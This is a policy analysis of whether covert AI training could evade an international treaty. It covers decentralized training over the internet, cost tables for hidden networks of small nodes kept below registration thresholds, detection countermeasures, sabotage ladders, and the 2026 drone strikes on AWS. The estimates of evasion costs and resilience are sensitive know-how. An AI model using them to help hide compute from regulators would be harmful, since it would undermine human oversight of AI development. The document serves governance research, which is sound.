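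Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates training time over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, each training step would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Links inside a modern data centre are thousands of times faster.

In 2023 researchers at Google introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each node keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. It then shares only the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now. With M nodes, the average difference is:

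average difference = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all nodes of (starting weights − node's new weights)

A second calculation uses this average to update the starting weights. Every node receives the updated weights and begins the next round. If nodes train alone for 500 steps per round, they exchange data only one five-hundredth as often as they would if they did so after every step, and Epoch AI reports that this reduces performance only slightly. Nodes can also compress the data they send.

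The main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately on different text. Rahman compares them to two walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on top of the hill between them. The problem gets worse with more nodes. Epoch AI infers from Google's experiments that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5.

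*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind. Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which repeatedly trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. Compression made the updates more than 146 times smaller, which helped keep the chips computing 94.5% of the time. The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66% for Llama 2, and 81% on a test of common sense, compared with 84%. The run is good evidence that the method works, but not that it can produce a frontier model, because Llama 2 came out in 2023.

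Two other projects have trained models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but only briefly. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a two-day run with 100 billion parameters that used roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's computation. The company 0G reached 107 billion parameters, but it simulated the slow connections and calls the run a proof of concept.

### How a run continues without some of its nodes

In a conventional training run, one broken chip can hold up all the others, because each step needs a contribution from every chip. The original DiLoCo had the same weakness whenever the nodes exchanged updates. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes this weakness by letting each group of chips train at its own pace.

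A central program, the synchroniser, collects updates from the groups one piece of the model at a time. It waits for a minimum number of groups (a quorum) to report, allows a short grace period if there is time, and then merges the updates it has. In most of the experiments the quorum was one group. If a group is missing, the synchroniser leaves it out of the average and the others keep training. When the missing group returns, it copies the current state of the model from another group and resumes training.

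The researchers tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work when divided into eight groups, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could drop its broken parts and continue. Five-billion-parameter models trained with the two methods did about equally well on tests. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) adds that training continued after entire groups were lost, and that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

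Unlike police raids, the simulated failures were random and temporary. A raid that seized one of eight groups would permanently remove an eighth of the chips. Google also ran the synchroniser on especially reliable machines, so the tests provide little evidence of what would happen if investigators seized it. The groups would presumably stop exchanging updates, but each would still have a fairly recent copy of the model to restart from.

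There is also evidence from runs that actually lost nodes. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, but each round used at most 20 of them and on average 16.9. Others were usually waiting to take the place of anyone who left. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, reports a run in which 330 nodes, most of them with consumer hardware, came and went over 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. These participants left one at a time and for their own reasons, but the software would have responded much the same way if the police had unplugged them.

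### What a hidden network could train

Rahman modelled a well-funded developer that keeps every node below the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100-equivalents. The nodes use ordinary connections of 100 megabits per second, and the authorities are actively looking for them. The run can last up to 740 days, a limit that comes from this formula:

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

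At current growth rates, a developer whose training run would take more than about four and a half months would do better to start later, with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which raises this limit to about two years. A treaty that slowed AI would therefore also give a developer who broke it more time to finish a training run.

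Rahman then estimates how much of the network's computation is useful:

useful computation = total computation × sync factor × compression factor × divergence factor

The sync factor reflects the harm done when nodes train alone between exchanges, a reduction of 2–10%. Compression causes a reduction of about 1%. The divergence factor reflects the effect of averaging copies of the model that have become different, and it ranges from 0.90 for small networks down to 0.15. A fourth factor applies when several nodes share one copy of the model.

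The table gives the cheapest network that Rahman found for each target. The last column shows how much computation a well-planned run in one place would need to produce an equally good model. It includes a further deduction for models that are too small for the amount of training they receive, which often happens when each node's memory is limited.

| Useful computation | Nodes | Hardware cost | Share of computation that is useful | Equivalent well-planned run |
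|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (limit in the MIRI draft) | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 26% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 42% | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (threshold in California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

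The useful share rises again in the last two rows because Rahman switches to a design in which pairs of nodes share a copy of the model.

These figures are a problem for rules that depend on a threshold. A developer could break the MIRI draft's limit with two nodes, and the 34 nodes needed to exceed the EU's threshold contain only 544 chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers brought that much computing power into China about every ten hours in 2025.

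The figures give less cause for alarm about how good the models would be. Going from 34 nodes to 4,706 multiplies the cost by 124 but the figure in the last column by only about three. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier seems too strong, since even the $3.8 billion network only matches a well-planned run with a third of GPT-5's computation. Rahman considers the last column too pessimistic for moderately overtrained models, which developers often choose because small models are cheaper to run. But the 625-node network would overtrain its model more than moderately, using 26 times the ideal amount of text for a model of that size.

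A covert developer could make up some of the difference with better algorithms. The later stages of training are also easier to spread across sites. In one of them, reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating practice answers, which nodes can do separately. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 nodes this way.

Splitting the work among many sites also slows it down. If only 15% of the 625-node network's computation is useful, the same chips in one building could finish in under four months instead of two years. The distributed programme would be harder to find on any given day, but it would have to stay hidden more than six times as long.

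### How far the estimates go beyond past runs

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The 34-node network would perform about 21 times as much useful computation, the 625-node network 79 times and the largest one about 200 times. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with up to 16 copies of a model and up to 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies.

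The 34-node estimate is the easiest to believe. By Rahman's hardware figures, that network has twice as many nodes as Covenant-72B used in an average round, but less than twice the computing power. Most of its extra computation comes from running for two years. However, Covenant's participants each had at least 18 H100-equivalents, so the MIRI draft would have required all of them to register. No published run has fully trained a model of that size on nodes below the registration threshold. Orion-100B used single chips, but it stopped after two days.

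The 625-node estimate is much more speculative. *Agora* provides some evidence that hundreds of nodes can work together, but its model had only 8.6 billion parameters and needed about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computation. Epoch AI's rule that eight times as many nodes costs a factor of 1.5 gives a rough check:

loss factor = 1.5^(log₈ N)

For 625 nodes the loss factor is about 3.5, so 28% of the computation would be useful. Rahman's estimate of 15% is more cautious. The two estimates agree on the general size of the loss, but this is only mildly reassuring because both rely on the same Google experiments.

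Rahman acknowledges that some assumptions favour the developer. One is that the supply of good training text is unlimited. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of words or word fragments, more than developers have so far collected from the open web. For networks in which nodes share a copy of the model, more conservative assumptions about compression would roughly halve the quality-adjusted computation at 2,000 nodes. Rahman still expects such networks to cross the legal thresholds, but considers the exact figures above 10^26 operations very uncertain.

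Epoch AI agrees that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible, but doubts that it will happen this decade. The computation used in the largest runs of this kind had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but at the end of 2025 it was still about a thousand times smaller. Epoch AI expects these projects to run short of chips because they depend on volunteers and small companies, while the leading companies can build data centres, which are more efficient. A government breaking a treaty, however, could buy its own chips and might accept the inefficiency to keep the training secret.

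### What one discovery does

If inspectors find and close one node in a network of 625, the programme loses 0.16% of its chips, which would add a little over a day to a two-year run. In a network of 34, losing one node would add about three weeks.

Inspectors are more likely to find at least one node if the network has more of them. If each of the 625 nodes independently has a 1% chance of discovery each year, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one within two years, and on average would find about 12, or 2% of the network. A single large site with the same yearly risk would have a 2% chance of discovery over two years, but the programme would lose everything if inspectors found it. The average loss is the same. Splitting up replaces a small risk of losing everything with a near-certainty of minor losses, provided that one discovery does not lead to others.

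That proviso is the programme's main weakness. If each node that inspectors find leads them to R others on average, and R is less than 1, a single discovery eventually exposes this many nodes:

nodes exposed = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

Suppose each discovered node leads inspectors to an average of R others. After a first discovery, the programme loses two nodes in total if R is 0.5, and ten if R is 0.9, which is still under 2% of the network. If R is above 1, each discovery leads to more than one other, and inspectors could find most of the network. A shared supplier, bank account or synchroniser could push R well above 1, because it might lead inspectors to dozens of nodes at once. The nodes also have to keep receiving one another's results, whereas Bitcoin miners' scattered machines only need to connect to a pool.

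Inspectors may struggle to prove that a small node is part of a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the draft treaty already forbids such networks, since it counts chips that work together as one cluster. But a node below the treaty's threshold is legal on its own, and its owner could deny doing anything prohibited. Inspectors would not have this problem with a large unregistered site, which would break the treaty whatever its chips were doing.

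In a network like Covenant-72B's, every node holds the entire model, so a raid could recover a nearly current copy of whatever the programme was training. An owner would find it hard to explain a model with 250 billion parameters that matched no published one. In a network like Orion-100B's, each machine holds only a slice of the model, which is weaker evidence. Logs, invoices and staff might still connect the node to others, and both Rahman and MIRI think inspecting one node could expose the whole operation. Nobody has tested this, because every large network so far has operated openly.

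Inspectors might also learn more by leaving the node alone for a while. The Montreal police learned who belonged to the Caviar network by seizing its drugs and postponing arrests. Watching a node would give the programme more time to train, but a month is only about 4% of a two-year run, so a few weeks of surveillance could be worthwhile.

### Countermeasures

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures and recommends all but the first two. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

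| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

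Bandwidth caps would work only if they were low enough to make the internet much worse for everyone. At 10 megabits per second, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost $2.8 billion, 90 times as much as at 100 megabits per second, but the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that limits on networking are of "increasingly questionable" use because large-scale training now needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth it once did. It adds that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling up.

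Monitoring internet traffic is weak for a similar reason. Each node would need less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can carry, and encryption would hide the content. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025), traffic patterns might reveal a developer who splits a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold, but only if the companies shared information with one another. Traffic records would probably be more useful after inspectors had found one node, since they could then trace where that node's data went instead of searching the entire internet.

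Rahman favours a chip registry partly because distributed training wastes computation and so needs more chips. But the 625-node network would use only about 31,000 older chips, and the largest network about 75,000, so a simple chip count would be even less likely to reveal either of them than to reveal a single hidden site with 100,000 chips.

Location checks would help more. A chip would respond to coded messages from servers at known places, and the delay in its response would set an upper limit on its distance from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. Thousands of chips ceasing to respond would also be a warning. But chips already in use lack this feature, and it cannot be added to most of them, so a programme could rely on old hardware for years.

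A distributed network strengthens whistleblowing more than any other countermeasure. Suppose 300 people know about a single site that needs four months for a training run, and 1,000 know about a network that needs two years. The network has about three times as many potential informants and gives them six times as long to come forward, so the risk of a leak is roughly 20 times as high. The absolute risk is much harder to estimate. At the leak rates Grimes took from past scandals, the network's risk would be between 1% and 35%. Some of the 1,000 may also not understand what they are working on, since a technician who services one small node sees nothing unusual.

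MIRI goes further and says that a network would need tens of thousands of nodes, so its operators could never be sure that nobody would report it. Rahman's own estimates are much lower, at 34 nodes for a training run of 10^25 operations and 4,706 for one of 10^26. A 34-node network might need only a few dozen people. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of chip export controls. Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training. Like other whistleblower schemes, this programme would have trouble reaching people who work for a foreign government.

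The memory limit would close a gap in the MIRI draft, which measures clusters only by computing speed. Fifty older A100 chips are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, about three times as much. A node with more memory can hold a larger model, which reduces the losses from splitting up the work. MIRI has therefore amended its definition so that owners must register any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s or has more than their 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight AI chips has about half that much memory, so few ordinary users would have to register.

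Rahman estimates that the change would reduce the largest model an unregistered node can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 operations by about 50%. MIRI had earlier announced that the cost would nearly double. Neither increase would deter a government, or even a rich company, from a run that now costs $31 million. More importantly, the developer would need about five times as many nodes to produce an equally good model, and so more premises, purchases and people who might talk.

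Challenge inspections are the only one of these measures that would put inspectors inside a node. As a precedent, Rahman points to the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. Those inspectors visited declared bases, but the nodes would be undeclared. At 18 inspections a year, visiting 625 nodes would take about 35 years. Because the rest of the network would keep running after each loss, Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected nodes in a coordinated operation. They would first have to identify enough of them. If the government itself was running the network, the operation would also depend on it admitting inspectors to dozens of sites at once, and it could use any delay at the first to clear out the others.

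## Seizure, sabotage and strikes against AI sites

To stop an AI site that investigators have found, a government could carry out the kind of coordinated inspection Rahman recommends, negotiate a closure, seize the chips, cut the power, impose sanctions, hack the site or bomb it. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not go beyond detection, and no government has publicly tried any of these measures on a secret AI site. The table therefore relies on inferences from nuclear plants, chip smugglers, Bitcoin mines and the commercial data centres that Iran hit in 2026.

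| Measure | What it removes | Evidence it preserves | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated closure | Whatever the owner agrees to give up | Nearly all, if inspectors can stay | Compliance, or equipment in storage for a restart |
| Seizure of chips | Chips and the copies of weights on site | Most, unless staff wipe the disks first | Changed habits at other sites; protests or retaliation |
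| Power cut-off | Working time | Nearly all, but the owner still holds it | Generators, or a move |
| Sanctions | Future supplies and income | All, but the owner still holds it | Smuggling, renting, domestic chips |
| Cyberattack | Time, files without a backup, sometimes equipment | Whatever the attacker copies first | Repairs, tighter security, hacking in return |
| Physical attack | Chips, cooling, buildings, perhaps staff | Little | Dispersal, tunnels, no more inspections, retaliation |

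Seizure is a large loss for the programme and gives investigators good evidence, because they then have the chips. But it requires physical control of the site, which a foreign government rarely has unless the host consents or has lost a war, as Iraq had in 1991. A negotiated closure can achieve nearly as much if the owner hands over the equipment. Iran, however, kept most of its dismantled centrifuges under its 2015 agreement and could reinstall them later.

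Cutting the electricity would be a weak measure on its own, because large data centres have backup generators. It might be more useful in the minutes before a raid. If investigators could disable the generators too, staff would have trouble copying weights to another site or wiping disks.

### What the MIRI draft provides after a violation

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects cheating can raise a formal concern, which the accused state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The member can also skip this step and request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council calls an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave.

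Raising a formal concern before inspecting a site would give a cheat about six days' warning. The racks from a site with 100,000 H100s would fill roughly 100 lorries, about as many as the inspectors at Fallujah saw leaving in 1991. An immediate inspection makes removing the racks much harder, but searches at the gate cannot stop data from leaving by cable. A link of 10 gigabits per second could carry more than 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model in 24 hours.

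If the Council decides that a state has broken the agreement, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend that members take "Protective Actions". The paper describes these broadly as other means of disrupting, slowing or impeding the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks). Members can also complain that another member has misused Protective Actions, which suggests that Scher and colleagues foresaw states using the treaty as a pretext.

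The draft makes a violation fairly easy to prove. A state can break the rules by leaving a large cluster undeclared or by deliberately hiding a site from other members' satellites. A state that built a secret data centre in a mine could be in breach on both counts before it trained anything.

The bigger obstacle is getting the Council to act. Its first members would be the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs a consensus among members, so on a plain reading either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort that builds on its intelligence agencies. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States would still have some information, but it would have to decide alone what to do.

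The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless the Council raises the number. Even if inspectors knew the address of every node in Rahman's 34-node network, they would need about 20 months to visit them all at one node per inspection. By then, the network's two-year training run would be nearly finished.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think that threats could restrain AI programmes without a treaty. The best-known version of this idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either side would have ruined both.

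Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state whose rival is racing towards superintelligence will sabotage the project before it succeeds, because waiting looks reckless. The rival could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain enough power to dictate to everyone else. They believe that this threat of sabotage is already the default situation, because sabotage is relatively easy. States only have to recognise the threat, and it should then deter them from racing.

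Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt training data, tamper with weights or make chips fail more often. A state could then turn to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and after that to physical attacks on data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

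The threat of attack can stop a dangerous AI project only if a rival can detect the project and disable it, and the project's leaders would rather stop than be attacked. A covert programme could undermine each of these conditions.

### Can rivals see the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true, but a military site can ban phones and disconnect its machines from the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That claim is too confident for a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, and it is wrong for a network of 16-chip nodes.

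The claim is much more plausible for the gigantic sites that Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have in mind. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, the AI company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt computing site, with American partners. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that two people confirmed the location, which had not been public. However, the UAE had announced the project, so Iran knew to look for it.

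A rival that finds an AI site still has to work out whether its chips are being used to pursue superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and hope that the threat of attack will persuade states to allow inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually examine a site's code and report only whether it complies. But a state cannot offer a hidden site for inspection without admitting that it exists.

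### Can sabotage stop it?

A project could build its data centre underground for protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be prohibitively difficult. The site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and rivals could sabotage it during the years of construction.

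These objections are strong for the world's largest supercomputer but weaker for a site of 5,000 chips, which could fit in an existing mine or factory. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a giant supercomputer is far harder to cool underground than a smaller installation.

Dispersal makes physical attack even less useful. Bombing one node of a 34-node network would delay it by about three weeks, and the next node might be in an office block. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centres far from cities so that attacks would not endanger civilians, but a covert programme has good reasons to build in or near them.

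Cyberattacks could work better against a dispersed network because the nodes run the same software and regularly exchange updates. A corrupted update from one node would become part of the average that every node receives, unless the software screened it out. If the operators noticed, they could restore an earlier copy of the model and lose only the work done since. Iran likewise recovered from Stuxnet within months.

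Another limitation of covert sabotage is that it cannot deter operators who mistake it for an ordinary fault, although it can still delay their project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training runs are so unpredictable that an attack can pass for such a fault. Faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run so often that a few more would hardly have stood out. Because unrecognised attacks do not deter, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, even if individual attacks stay secret.

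### Does the threat deter?

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM mostly relies on denial. If a programme has spread its chips across many sites and backed up its weights, its leaders may reasonably expect it to survive an attack on any one site, which makes denial much less effective.

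The remaining option is to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which does not require the attacker to find the site. The attacker would only need to prove that the programme exists, so the threat could be used against a programme that satellites cannot find. It is also the most dangerous step in the escalation ladder, and a nuclear-armed government might doubt that a rival would start a wider war over chips it could not locate.

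Threats can also push programmes into hiding, as the attack on Osirak probably did in Iraq. To counter this, Hendrycks and colleagues propose agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that treaty because each wanted the other to remain vulnerable and they could check much of each other's compliance by satellite. A similar agreement on data centres could discourage enormous bunkers, but checking that nobody had put 5,000 chips in an old factory would be much harder.

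MAIM is most convincing for a project that needs one enormous site. It gives a government that expects to be attacked a reason to spread its work across many small sites, even if progress is slower, and the remaining projects would then be harder to watch. Rivals would still gain something, because splitting up a training run wastes much of its computation.

### The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

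On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

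Much of the harm came from the loss of supporting systems. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that the fire brigade shut off both the mains power and the generators at one UAE site. Water from firefighting caused further damage, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* adds that cooling systems failed. An attacker may therefore be able to stop a data centre without hitting most of its chips.

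The strikes also defeated the company's protection against failures. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. A region can survive the loss of one zone. The UAE region had three zones and lost two at once. The Bahrain region lost one in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

Customers who could move recovered quickly. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Dubai, shifted its operations to other AWS regions overnight. The news service EnterpriseAM, also an AWS customer, moved its website to another region and restored missing data by hand from its own computers. It reported that Careem, the delivery company Talabat and several financial firms were working again, while the app and contact centre of one large bank, ADCB, were still down. AWS leaves customers to arrange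 their own remote backups, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, so those who had prepared had a great advantage.

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations* (2026). Amazon said many customers there were already running their applications from other parts of the world.

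Repairs were far slower. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS wrote in its notices, which Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces, that it had exhausted every option for recovering the lost data in Bahrain. In mid-November, both regions were still out of service, and AWS did not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

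A covert programme that keeps its backup copy of the weights in a neighbouring building or the same city may lose it along with the original. Bombing a secret data centre could also hinder investigators. If the owner could not recover the data after six months with full access to the sites, an attacker could easily destroy the logs and purchase records that might have led to other sites.

### Why Amazon is an imperfect guide

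AWS had more than 20 other working regions and publicly urged its customers to move to them. A secret programme would have far fewer places to go and would have to hide the move. Its work would also be harder to transfer, because a training run that loses 5,000 H100s needs other AI chips that are unused and already connected, whereas a delivery app can run on ordinary rented servers.

The customers in Bahrain also had several weeks between losing the first zone and losing the second. But an attacker who had mapped a covert programme would try to hit all its sites at the same time.

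Amazon's slow repairs are a better guide, but an imprecise one. A rich company with ordinary access to suppliers had not restored either region after more than eight months, and a secret programme would have to buy replacements without attracting attention. But fighting continued in the area for much of that time, and AWS may have seen little point in rebuilding quickly where drones might strike again. A government might accept that risk for a project it considered vital.

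Attackers would also learn less about damage to a secret site than to a public one. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit one of its data centres, but it confirmed the drone strikes two days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Its public status page then showed which zones were down, and Iran could read it too. A covert programme would publish nothing, or might exaggerate its losses to discourage a second attack.

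The UAE's reaction is the best evidence so far of how a government responds when someone attacks data centres on its territory. It had planned to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. In September, Reuters reported that the rest of the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The plans were not final, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Still, the UAE has kept the project and seems to have responded to the attacks by making its data centres harder to hit, which MAIM's proposed agreements would discourage.

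### Chips within the other side's reach

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would deliberately keep data centres vulnerable. After an agreement, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither could defend its chips there for long, but each could destroy its own before the other side captured them.

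Under Plan A, if the agreement collapsed, both countries would lose their large data centres and fall back on smaller stocks of chips that they had agreed in advance. This is meant to prevent a new race, which would be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement had stopped because the world would have many more AI chips by then. The AI Futures Project worries that if the data centres were further from the opponent, the two countries might fight over them, or one might keep its chips. Having the owner destroy its own chips also avoids the need for bombing.

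A supplement to Plan A estimates a roughly 50% chance that the agreement will break down or weaken significantly within ten years.

The arrangement covers only chips that both sides know about, and using it would make hidden chips more valuable. Suppose, as in one branch of Plan A, that a covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million worldwide, or 0.25% of the total. If the two countries then destroyed their large data centres and only 10 million H100-equivalents remained worldwide, the same project would hold 5%. A government that suspected its rival of hiding chips would therefore have reason to hesitate before destroying its own.

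### Acting at once or watching

Investigators who find one site can stop it immediately or leave it running and use it to look for others, as the Montreal police did when they left the Caviar traffickers free. For an AI programme, the choice depends on how much of the programme the known site contains, how likely the operators are to notice the surveillance, and how soon they could do something irreversible, such as training a dangerous model and sending copies abroad.

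A rough comparison is possible. If q is the chance that the operators notice and escape, and f is the chance that they finish in the meantime, then:

expected gain from waiting = (1 − q) × (1 − f) × share of the programme found by the end

Suppose a programme has five equal sites and investigators know of one. Acting now removes 20% of its capacity. If a month of surveillance would reveal two more sites, with a 25% chance that the operators notice and no chance that the programme finishes in that time, waiting removes 45% on average. Waiting is better unless the chance of being noticed is above two thirds. If there is also a 50% chance that the programme finishes within the month, waiting removes 22.5% on average, only slightly more than acting now. This comparison may still overstate the value of acting now, since a programme that has lost one of its five sites could still finish.

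By the same reasoning, investigators should act quickly if they find a single site with 100,000 H100s and no sister sites, because further surveillance would reveal little and the site could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about 15 days. They have much more reason to wait if they have found one node of a slow, dispersed network.

Covert sabotage could make waiting safer. If hackers reduced a programme's useful computation by a fifth, a two-year run would take six months longer, giving investigators more time to find other nodes. The same interference would delay the 15-day run by only about four days. An engineer who investigates the faults may also find the intruder and warn the other sites.

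The MIRI draft would make it difficult to watch a site discreetly through the treaty's institutions. A state requesting an inspection would have to present its suspicion to a Council on which the suspected state may sit. The treaty's technical body must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China, although it has to protect whistleblowers' identities. If an engineer told that body about a secret Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would apparently be entitled to the report. An American agency that wanted to find any other sites before China learned of the discovery would have to withhold its evidence from the treaty's institutions.

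## What decides survival, and how AI programmes differ from human conspiracies

Where the aftermath is known, losing a site, a shipment or a stock of machines seldom ended an effort on its own. The table includes Amazon, which was not running a covert programme, because it is the only owner of large computing sites that has had to recover from an air attack.

| Case | What it lost | What it kept | Response | Recovery time | What stopped it |
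|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor | Scientists, money, some fuel | Reconstitution by another method | 4½ years to separate any uranium | Defeat in war, then inspections and sanctions |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor, by the US account | Unclear | None known | No known recovery | Perhaps the loss itself |
| Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | About 8,000 others, workshops, staff | Reconstitution | Months | Nothing, though a 2015 agreement shrank the programme |
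| Iran, 2025–26 | Almost 22,000 centrifuges, main plants | Many experts; uranium that nobody can locate | Tunnelling, a few repairs | None visible at the main plants | Unsettled |
| Caviar drug network, 1994–96 | 11 shipments | All its members | Persistence | It kept working throughout | Arrests |
| Online drug markets, 2014 | Servers | Many sellers and buyers | Move to other markets | Months for the trade | Nothing stopped the trade |
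| Chinese Bitcoin miners, 2021 | Permission to operate | Machines | Relocation or hiding | Weeks for some small miners, six months for the world network | Nothing stopped the trade |
| Hao Global, chip smugglers, 2025 | Chips and cash worth over $50 million | Some members, for a while | An alleged attempt to carry on | Unknown | Arrests |
| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Two cloud regions | More than 20 other regions | Customers moved | Hours to days for prepared customers, over eight months for the sites | Not applicable |

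### What the survivors kept

The nine cases differ too much to give a survival rate, and any pattern in them is an inference. Still, every effort that recovered had kept most of its skilled staff and had someone willing to keep paying them. The two criminal groups stopped when police arrested their members. Keeping the staff was not enough for Iraq, which still had thousands of nuclear workers after 1991 but could no longer decide who entered its buildings.

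How quickly a programme recovers seems to depend mainly on its equipment. Iran recovered from Stuxnet within months because its workshops survived, but its main plants have not recovered from the 2025 strikes, which also hit much of the industry that made its centrifuges. An AI programme might likewise replace a tenth of its chips fairly easily if its suppliers stayed in business, but struggle to replace all of them if investigators also closed the supply route.

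Spare sites helped less than one might expect. Iraq's second enrichment plant had no machines in it and looked just like the first. Amazon designed its UAE region to survive the loss of one data centre, but it lost two. A spare site is useful only if it already works and the attacker cannot reach it, and such a site is expensive.

State backing funded Iraq's decade of slow work and allowed Iran to shut inspectors out. It also brings the risk of being bombed by enemy states, which hashish importers don't face.

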